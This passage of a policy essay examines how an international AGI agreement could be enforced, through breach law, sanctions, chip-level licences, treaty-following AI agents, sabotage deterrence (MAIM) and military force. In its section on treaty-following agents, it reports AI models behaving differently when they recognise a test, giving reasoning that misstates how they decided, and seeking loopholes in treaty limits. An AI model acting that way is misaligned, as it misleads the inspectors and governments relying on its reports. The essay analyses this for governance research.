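The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. Short-notice inspections would also need consensus, so either could block one that might have produced the evidence. The draft sets no deadline for a ruling. These rules could work well against a third country that both powers wanted to stop, but in a dispute between the two, each government would have to decide for itself whether the other had complied.

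Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the agreement's technical staff pass all their information, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments, which also run their own verification. Washington could then conclude that China was cheating and impose sanctions without winning a vote. But other countries would hear opposite verdicts from the two most powerful members, and those that wanted to avoid the cost of sanctions could accept China's.

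An independent panel could make it harder to use such a disagreement as an excuse. The draft already lets the head of the technical staff change the computing limits in an emergency for thirty days before the council has to approve the change. The parties could give the panel a similar power to issue provisional findings. Neither superpower would have to accept the findings, but other states could begin to act on them within days.

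### The law of breach and the Security Council

If a treaty has no provisions on violations, the general law of treaties still provides a remedy. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a *material breach* as an unjustified repudiation of a treaty, or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement. A state particularly affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party, as a breakout to AGI surely would.

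Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the other parties to resume development lawfully after a material breach, but imposes no further penalty on the violator. The convention normally requires at least three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. An AGI agreement should define its own material breaches and set a much shorter notice period. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

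States can also respond to a breach with measures outside the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about binding AI systems to international agreements, distinguishes two kinds. *Retorsion* is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as breaking off diplomatic relations. *Countermeasures* are acts that would normally be illegal, such as sanctions that violate a trade agreement, but the other side's breach excuses them.

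The UN International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility require countermeasures to be commensurate with the injury and to aim to bring the violator back into compliance. Deterrence may require more, because a penalty large enough to make up for undetected cheating may far exceed the injury to any one state. Parties that want penalties this large should consent to them in the treaty.

The UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions. It needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members, who include the United States and China. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. The United States and China could therefore each veto sanctions against themselves. The Council would be useful only against states that no permanent member wanted to protect.

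### The Baruch Plan

The United States once tried to get rid of this veto. In 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs, a group of its officials and scientists wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for the international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the group did not think inspections were enough. It wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium supply, run every dangerous facility, and spread these facilities across several countries so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

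Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, changed the plan before presenting it that June. He called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States gave up very little, and the United States could then have abandoned the process without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

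Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded within days with a plan that put American disarmament first. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. That December, ten members voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which others understood as an effective veto. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

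Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 the American government had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet Union was also interested in propaganda, and in learning about the American bomb programme.

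Baruch concentrated on removing the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably strategically worthless. If the agreement had broken down, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, which a state could make without the Council's permission, so removing the veto would not have made the Soviet Union any easier to coerce. Negotiators of an AGI agreement would do better to work on the order in which each side reveals its secrets, so that neither has to expose itself while the other can still walk away.

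The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan's failure. It is a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, and a large shock might have changed the outcome. The balance between the rivals was also different, because Baruch was asking a country without the bomb to accept punishment from the only country that had it, whereas the United States and China both have advanced AI.

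### Why a threat to punish may not be believed

The threat of sanctions deters a government only if it expects other countries to impose them, and those countries must decide after the violation has already happened. They would lose exports, jobs and perhaps political support by imposing sanctions, while any benefit might be uncertain or years away. A government that knows this may cheat, expecting the others to protest but not impose sanctions.

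The problem gets worse when many states have to act together. Suppose an embargo by ten states would stop a violator, and each state would gain 3 from this and lose 2 in trade. Each is then better off by 1. But if nine states are enough to make the embargo work, the tenth can keep trading, gain 3 and lose nothing. Each state prefers to be the one that stays out, and if several do, the embargo fails.

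A state that stays out of an embargo may even profit. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980. Argentina refused to join the embargo and sold the Soviet Union large amounts of grain at high prices. American farmers complained, and President Reagan lifted the restrictions in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

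An AGI breakout would threaten the countries imposing penalties far more directly than that invasion did, which should make them more willing to accept losses. But a government that thought AGI was decades away, or that the accusation was a pretext for trade protection, would have little reason to join them.

### Penalties agreed in advance

Governments can make threats of punishment more believable by agreeing on the penalties before anyone knows who will cheat. They can pass the necessary laws when they join, list the goods each will stop selling to a violator, and agree to compensate members that lose the most trade. American laws that made nonproliferation sanctions more likely are a partial precedent, although presidents could still get around them.

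The parties can also change what happens if they fail to agree. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any remaining participant could report a serious violation. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so an ally of the violator could not use its own veto to block the sanctions. When Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in 2025, the sanctions returned in law, though Russia and China do not recognise them.

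Similarly, World Trade Organization members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the one that won the case, agree to reject it. If the Executive Council in the MIRI draft worked this way, a panel's finding would stand unless the United States and China both rejected it. Neither country could block a finding against itself with its own vote, though it could still ignore the finding.

Automatic penalties are dangerous when the evidence is poor, because a false alarm could set off an embargo before anyone could correct it. The triggers should therefore be events that are hard to dispute. Refusing inspectors access to a site is a good candidate, since the MIRI draft requires a state to admit them within 24 hours of the council's decision. An unapproved training run above the limit is another. The first penalties should also be easy to reverse, such as a pause in chip deliveries.

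Each party could also hand over something valuable at the start. Scher and colleagues suggest placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. The host could impose this penalty without giving up trade, and might even keep the chips. But it would need the courage to seize a superpower's property, and the owner would want to be sure that the host would not do so without cause.

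### Chips that refuse prohibited work

Enforcement could also be built into the chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie discuss a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could give inspectors proof of what the chip had been doing, or block computations that broke agreed rules. For example, it might prevent the chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks.

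A group of governments would control the rules. The processor would accept a new version only if all of them had signed it cryptographically, so no member could relax the rules alone. Each version would expire after a set period, perhaps three months. A chip without a valid version would shut down or allow only basic uses.

Governments could also make each chip depend on an operating licence that they renewed regularly. This would make threats of punishment much more credible. To impose an embargo, a government has to act against its own exporters, but it could disable a violator's chips by letting their licences expire. The penalty would also affect AI development directly, and it would take effect within weeks if the licences were short.

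The difficulty is deciding which powers must sign a chip's licence. If a licence from any one major power is enough, which Aarne and Petrie suggest as a protection against abuse, the United States could keep its own chips running while it broke the agreement. If every power has to sign, China could shut down American data centres over an unrelated dispute. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a majority extend existing rules when the members cannot agree on new ones. But if there are only two members, a majority requires both, so each would still have a veto.

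Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine whether states would keep such an agreement. Mutual compliance is worth 1 to each state. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. Winning is worth *W*. If one state cheats, a race begins, which ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. If there is no catastrophe, the state that cheated first wins with probability *p*. Compliance is the better choice when

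*W × (1 − d) × p < 1*

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that *W* is at most 1.5 and *d* at least 10 percent. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it gives a state at least about a 74 percent chance of winning. Raising *W* to 2 lowers that threshold to 56 percent. If *W* is above about 2.2, cheating is worthwhile even at a 50 percent chance, which is roughly what a cheater would have if an equally strong rival noticed at once. People who expect AGI to bring world domination would probably set *W* well above that. A greater risk of catastrophe raises the threshold, to about 75 percent if *W* is 2 and the risk is one in three.

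Hardware is useful in this model if it keeps *p* low, and chips that only report violations may do this better than chips that prevent them. If a report shows that China is cheating, the United States can put its own unrestricted chips to work immediately. But if the chips enforce the rules and China secretly finds a way around them, American chips would still be restricted while Chinese chips would not. China could even refuse to sign the update that would remove the restrictions on American chips. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable in most cases.

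They make an exception for a breakout too fast for the victim to respond. If reports arrived almost immediately, the cheater might have to succeed within hours, which they thought implausible in 2025. Reporting also leaves both countries with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement failed, a very fast race could follow. Chips that enforce rules would slow the collapse.

One of several remaining technical problems is that each country would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design, as people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of doing with two American encryption standards. Rivals could design the processor together, or each put its own processor in every device and have the device lock if the processors' outputs differed. They could also take apart a random sample of devices. Examining one in a thousand would give them about a 63 percent chance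 of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

Rules that a chip can apply are also hard to write. A chip can count operations, but the same computation may be harmless or dangerous depending on what someone does with the result. Older chips would lack the processor, and a government could claim that some newer ones had been lost in transit. Licences would help with missing chips, since nobody would renew the licences on them. Chip companies would still need years to develop such hardware and install enough of it, so an agreement signed soon would have to begin with other penalties.

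### AI agents bound to a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a similar limit on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A treaty-following agent would do what its government asked unless the task would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, it would look for treaty provisions that might apply, interpret them, and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was too high, it would refuse and might suggest a lawful alternative. In an AGI agreement, such agents could refuse to help design a banned training run.

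AI agents that refused to help violate an agreement would make cheating harder, because a government could not simply order them to do it. Their refusal might matter more as agents replace people who would have objected. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell the press, and they may fear prosecution later. An agent loyal only to its government would have fewer reasons to hesitate. The article cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. If each side could trust the other's agents to refuse, both might settle for less intrusive inspections and keep more of their secrets.

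AI systems now reason about law well enough to make the idea plausible. In one experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, and the judges scored them average to superior. The judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity.

It is harder to tell whether an agent would reliably obey the treaty. Some models have behaved well when they recognised a test and differently at other times. A model's written reasoning may also differ from how it reached its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but did not follow it when answering questions. An agent's explanation could therefore mislead an inspector about why the agent judged an action lawful.

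An agent might also look for a loophole, reasoning that the limits do not apply to it because treaties bind states and it is not a state. The parties could prevent this by stating in the treaty that the limits cover their agents. They would also need to state that a government is responsible for what its agents do, because under current law an agent's violation might not count as the state's own act. That would give the state an excuse and leave the other parties without a clear legal basis for countermeasures.

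The most serious weakness is that a government planning a breakout would not use treaty-following agents. It could retrain them, change their instructions or run a different model in a secret data centre. The other side would need to verify which model was running on which chips and that nobody had altered it. Treaty-following agents therefore depend on the same hardware verification as the rest of the agreement. Until that verification exists, they would mainly prevent violations that a government did not intend, such as an agent breaking the rules because it expected its government to benefit.

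## Sabotage and military force

Sanctions and embargoes leave a violator's data centres running. A government that expects to reach AGI within months may put up with them, leaving its rivals to either disable the project or let it succeed. An agreement can permit force as a last resort. Some strategists think the threat of force could also deter rivals without an agreement.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

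*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the best-known plan for doing without an agreement, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the company Scale AI.

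They argue, as Katzke and Futerman do, that rivals would attack out of fear for their survival. No promise to use superintelligence peacefully would reassure them, and even the builder's allies would be in danger if the builder lost control of the system.

The sabotage would escalate in steps, each giving the other side a chance to back down. It would start with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

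Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already in a state of MAIM, because AI projects are so easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, but one that is stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing.

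MAIM is more convincing as a forecast than as a description of 2026. There is little sign so far that the threat of sabotage restrains anyone. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the draft treaty, asks why governments have not already gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

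### Whether sabotage would deter a race

An attack that only stops a project may not deter a government from starting it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. The payoffs used earlier show the problem. Suppose sabotage works with probability *s* and returns both states to mutual restraint, worth 3, while a violator that escapes it gets 4. Racing is then worth *4 − s*, which is never less than 3. To deter the violator, a successful attack must also cost it some further amount *k*:

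*4(1 − s) + (3 − k)s ≤ 3*, or *k ≥ (1 − s) / s*

If sabotage works four times in five, *k* only has to be 0.25, and the money wasted on the project might be enough. If the prize is 20, *k* has to be 4.25 at the same success rate, and 17 if sabotage works only half the time. The attackers would then have to threaten things the violator values far more than its data centres.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would work so often, because developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In exercises where people played the American and Chinese governments, he often saw both sides sabotage each other and continue developing AI. If each lost a third of its speed, both would take 50 percent longer to reach superintelligence,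 but they would still be racing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to race, because it could steer that state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage could slow a race, but it is weaker than the original claim that states would give up the race.

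### Unclear red lines

Under the red line Hendrycks proposes, rivals would attack if a large fleet of AI systems began doing AI research with no human help. Abecassis thinks this is dangerously late, since such systems might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. The line is also easy to approach gradually, because AI already does part of the research and its share can keep rising without any single step that would justify an attack.

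A foreign government would also struggle to tell how close a project was to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate this difficulty. These proponents hope that threats would persuade rivals to admit inspectors, but Abecassis notes that this is circular, because a state needs the inspectors' information to know when to carry out its threat.

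In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that a vague line can still deter. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid. The comparison is only partly apt, because a rise in AI's share of research from 60 to 70 percent is much less obvious than a national blackout.

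Abecassis would move the line back to the concentration of chips in data centres, or to the factories that make them. Outsiders can see these more easily and have longer to respond. But forbidding them means giving up much of the benefit of more advanced AI, and most governments would first want an agreement that bound their rivals.

### Hardened projects and better algorithms

Bombing a data centre does not destroy what researchers have learned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips would continue to appear, and training could spread across many smaller sites, until large data centres were no longer necessary. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but not halt it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly accept this. They want MAIM to give states some years to build a system of deterrence that they can verify.

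A state could also protect its project from sabotage. AI systems might find and fix so many software flaws that cyberattacks stopped working, and better surveillance might catch saboteurs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that missiles would then be the only threat left, which would make every crisis more dangerous.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might reject MAIM by hardening its data centres, concealing its progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines, and say it keeps open the chance of winning. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that hardening takes time and money away from the race, and that a state which hardens its project while refusing to talk reveals its intentions, so rivals might attack before the work was finished. MAIM's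 supporters therefore want states to leave their projects vulnerable on purpose, which neither government is likely to do unless the other does the same and can prove it.

### Misjudgement and nuclear escalation

Nuclear deterrence works because a missile attack is unmistakable and the victim can almost certainly destroy the attacker in return. Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage of AI has neither feature. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, so nobody needs to retaliate or even to know who carried out the sabotage. But a victim that cannot identify the saboteur may blame the wrong country.

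The victim may also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Whether a government would attack depends on how bad it thinks domination by a rival would be. Suppose China cannot catch up, values mutual restraint at 3 and nuclear war at −100, and expects an attack on the American project to succeed half the time. If it values American domination at 0, attacking makes sense only when the chance of nuclear war is below about 1.5 percent. If it values domination at −50, that threshold rises to about 35 percent. A strong fear of domination therefore makes a government's threat to attack credible, but also makes the government willing to accept a high risk of nuclear war.

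Mistakes add to the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that considers a missile strike on a site because it wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system there, perhaps after the rival has begun to hide its work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and they are right that governments might consider attacking without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot tell whether a race or a deterrence regime carries the greater nuclear risk, and they leave open whether states should adopt MAIM.

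### Force under the MIRI draft

Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows the use of force, which it calls "Protective Actions". A party may act when it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence or is about to. It may use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy AI hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies it must come after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

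The draft tries to keep such an attack limited:

- The attacker has to publish its reasons, what it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It may not use the attack to take territory, seize resources or change a government.
- It must stop once the parties verify that the project has ended or the chips are gone.
- Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these rules.

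Most treaties leave such threats implicit, but Scher and colleagues state theirs openly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement, especially against leaders who think superintelligence would benefit them.

Each party decides for itself whether the evidence justifies an attack, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The promise not to retaliate is also weak, because a government whose data centres have just been bombed was already willing to break the treaty.

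### Off-switches that several states control

A more orderly way to stop a project is to build off-switches into its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest putting such switches under joint control, and a proposal published in 2026 builds a whole system around them. States would pool most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored facilities, where an international organisation would develop AI for all the member states. A member that broke the rules would lose access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power.

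The member states would also hold remote switches, and any group of about 30 percent of them could shut the facilities down. With 20 members, six would be enough. This would prevent a violator's allies from shielding it, which they can do in the Security Council. The facilities would be far from cities, so that if the organisation itself went wrong, a well-armed state could destroy a site without killing many people.

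The low threshold also lets six governments halt everyone's AI over an unrelated dispute. The proposal allows for a higher threshold, possibly above half, but that would make it easier for a violator's allies to protect it. The United States would have to give up its lead in computing power. A host country could also seize the facility on its soil and try to remove the switches.

Finding hidden chips remains the weakest part of verification, and pooling would not help inspectors do it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect control over declared facilities to remain more effective as dangerous training requires fewer chips, because inspectors monitor each chip there.

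To get the superpowers to join, the 2026 proposal suggests that European states announce, in deliberately vague terms, when they would escalate against a country developing advanced AI alone. The last step would be conventional missile strikes on data centres. The proposal argues that these strikes need not provoke a nuclear response, since Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking one. But Russia had invaded Ukraine and was already at war with it, so this is weak evidence of how Washington would react if an ally bombed the United States in peacetime.

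### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for any of these plans, and their results vary widely.

| Attack | Target | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | A reactor near Baghdad | Disputed | A larger, secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | Apparently permanent | No known attempt to rebuild |
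| Iran, around 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Estimates from months to two years | Iran replaced them and expanded enrichment |
| Iran, June 2025 | The main enrichment sites | American estimates from a few months to two years | Loss of inspections, then a new war |
| Iran, 2026 | Nuclear sites again | No sign of repairs by October | War and continuing doubt about the uranium |

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. International inspectors visited the reactor and French technicians worked there, so Iraq could not easily have used it to make a bomb in secret. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium at hidden sites. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000. Hamza is a disputed witness, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors did find a large programme they had previously missed. The war and these inspections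 ended it.

The strikes on Iran in June 2025 did serious damage, but the United States and Israel attacked again about nine months later. In October 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the sites hit in 2025 or 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). So the attacks have held back Iran's known facilities for well over a year.

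Before the first strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that Iran may still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. Inspectors still cannot check the stockpile, and in November the IAEA did not know exactly where an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

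The attackers have also not got what they wanted from Iran's government. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reported that in October, seven months into the war, the American vice president was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity. In September 2025, when the first campaign looked like a short one, Hendrycks and Khoja had compared MAIM to American pre-emption in Iran. By late 2026, the comparison supported their critics' case at least as much as their own.

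Force worked best in Syria, where the project depended on one building that a weak state could not replace. A small country with a single large data centre might be similarly vulnerable. The United States and China have many data centres, and nuclear weapons as well. The closest parallel to attacking either of them is the strike on China's nuclear sites that American officials considered in 1963 and 1964. They raised the idea with Moscow but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

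### The UN Charter

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many states and lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might arise later.

Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so bombing a data centre to prevent superintelligence would probably be illegal without the Security Council's approval. Threatening to bomb one would probably be illegal too, because the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if the use of force itself would be. A cyberattack that destroys equipment may well count as force. Quiet interference with a training run may not, although it can still violate the other state's sovereignty.

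Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly that self-defence may require acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and suggest that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself be considered an act of war. Governments might come to accept these views, but the precedents are against them. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak as a clear violation of the Charter. The United States can veto any such resolution about its own strikes on Iran, but a veto doesn't make the strikes lawful.

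A treaty could change the law only slightly. The Charter takes priority over other agreements, so *Article XII* could not create a right to attack countries that never joined. Parties might consent in advance to action on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent remains valid if the government later objects. A state that had left the agreement would have a stronger objection.

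### Whether an agreement makes force more likely

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that limited enforcement that the parties have agreed to is unlikely to raise the risk of military escalation. Under an agreement, the parties can judge a rival against a definite limit instead of guessing its intentions, and inspectors can correct a false alarm before anyone acts on it. The agreement also provides milder penalties to try before force.

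An agreement can commit leaders to using force. President Obama warned Syria in 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross a red line, and when Syria used them a year later, he came under pressure to attack. A government that has promised to stop violators may strike on weak evidence to protect its credibility.

The result depends on how far the agreement reduces violations and how much it raises the chance of a violent response to each one. With invented figures:

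| | Chance that a project alarms others | Chance that they then use force | Overall chance of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Agreement that permits force | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Agreement that requires force | 10% | 60% | 6% |

The MIRI draft permits force without requiring it, which is the safer choice. The draft would be safer still if the right to attack depended on the same clear triggers as automatic sanctions, because "credible evidence" that someone intends to build superintelligence leaves much more room for error or pretext.

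The effect would also differ between countries. With or without an agreement, the United States and China could not attack each other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so an agreement would reduce the danger between them mainly by preventing false alarms. A smaller state would face a more credible threat of attack than it does now, because neither superpower would protect it from the other. Most such states would probably give up a forbidden project, but one that refused would be more likely to be attacked than without an agreement.

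## Giving states reasons to join

Under the law of treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A country that stayed out could therefore build AGI without breaking the agreement, and inspectors would have no right to enter its data centres. Members could still sanction or threaten outsiders, but doing this to every state that preferred to stay out would be expensive, so the agreement has to make membership attractive.

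### Why a state may stay outside

A country that stays out of an agreement still gets much of its benefit. If the United States and China halt frontier development, the whole world is safer, including countries that accept no limits or inspections. Companies in those countries could also sell AI services that members' companies are forbidden to sell, and hire researchers who lost their jobs because of the halt.

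The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, says that states that don't join would burden those that do. Members would have to pay to monitor non-members, and a member that wanted to cheat could secretly move its research to a non-member's territory. These burdens are heaviest at the start, when there are many non-members and few members to share the work. Reluctance to join could also spread, because companies that expect unregulated competition from abroad will lobby their governments to stay out.

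The economist Barrett studied treaties that no third party can enforce (*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, 1994). In a later version of the theory, he assumed that states keep every treaty they sign, much as Chayes and Chayes expect, and asked how many would sign (*A Theory of International Cooperation*, 1998).

One of his examples has five identical states. Each state that holds back loses 4 but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. The members choose together whatever is best for them as a group.

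| Number of members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

A single member would not hold back, because it would lose 4 and gain only 3. Two members would each gain 2 by holding back. A third state would not join them, because it gets 6 by staying outside and only 5 by joining. Full membership would not last either. One of the five could leave and get 12 instead of 11, a second could then leave and get 9 instead of 8, and a third could get 6 instead of 5. The last two would stay, because if either left, both would end up with 0. So only two states join, although all five would be better off if everyone did.

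The members could threaten to end the treaty if anyone left. If all five believed the threat, they would stay, since a state that left would fall from 11 to 0. But once one state had left, the other four would get 8 each by keeping the treaty and nothing by ending it. Barrett argues that governments can always meet and renegotiate, so the four would keep the treaty, and a state thinking of leaving would know they would.

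In this model, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit. Here that ratio is 4/3, so two states join. If restraint cost 149 and brought a benefit of 1, as many as 150 states would join, but each would gain only 1 from the treaty. Treaties therefore attract the most members when cooperation is worth the least. Barrett also finds that states' willingness to keep their promises hardly helps, because a threat strong enough to stop members from leaving would also stop them from cheating. He concludes that free riding limits cooperation more than noncompliance does.

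AGI differs from Barrett's example in two ways. Most frontier development happens in two countries, so an agreement with few members could achieve a lot at first. But one outsider that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could eliminate the benefit for everyone, which no single polluter can do. As AGI becomes cheaper to build, membership has to become nearly universal.

### How the Montreal Protocol attracted members

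In the example, a state loses 1 by joining once two others have signed. Either trade restrictions that lowered each outsider's payoff by 1.5 or a members-only benefit worth 1.5 would make joining the better choice and bring in all five states. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used both methods.

Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The protocol barred members from importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members, and later from exporting the chemicals to them. It also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, non-members had a smaller market to trade in. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to set up a fund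 to pay for the switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Barrett credits the threat of trade restrictions with deterring free riders, but he also thinks the problem was unusually easy because each industrial country benefited enough from a ban to want one even if no other country had acted. The protocol mainly had to persuade poorer countries to join and keep factories from moving to states outside it.

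The United States and China would have the most to give up under an AGI agreement, and neither is willing to stop alone. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a better guide to bringing in other states once those two have agreed than to getting the two to agree.

### Climate clubs

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed using trade in a similar way against climate change. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. *Earth stewardship* describes the general aim as changing a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, where each state prefers to do its part if most others do.

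Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions. Without a tariff, no stable club cut emissions much. At a carbon price of $25 per tonne, a tariff of a few percent was enough to persuade nearly all of them to join, but at $100 even a 10 percent tariff was not enough. As in Downs and colleagues' model of tariff agreements, deeper commitments required heavier penalties.

The tariff would conflict with existing trade rules, and outsiders might retaliate. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation, which would require wide agreement. Poor countries that depend on exports might have to join on terms they had no part in setting. The Group of Seven left out the tariff when it founded its own Climate Club in 2022.

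A club tariff would work best on countries with no prospect of building AGI, because they would give up little by joining. In the MIRI Technical Governance Team's more targeted version for AI, members would ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that companies could not profit by moving somewhere with looser rules.

### What members could receive

Computing power is probably the most useful benefit to offer. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests giving members access to the coalition's monitored data centres for socially beneficial work, with technical help and subsidies for poorer countries. Members could use the chips remotely, so hardware would not be spread across more sites for inspectors to visit. Non-members would not get chips or chip-making equipment.

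Access to the best permitted models is also valuable. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users, just after the company had given institutions in fifteen partner countries access to its most advanced model. Washington later lifted the restriction. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats this as a reminder of how far other countries depend on American decisions. It calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". The larger this premium is, the more a state loses by being shut out.

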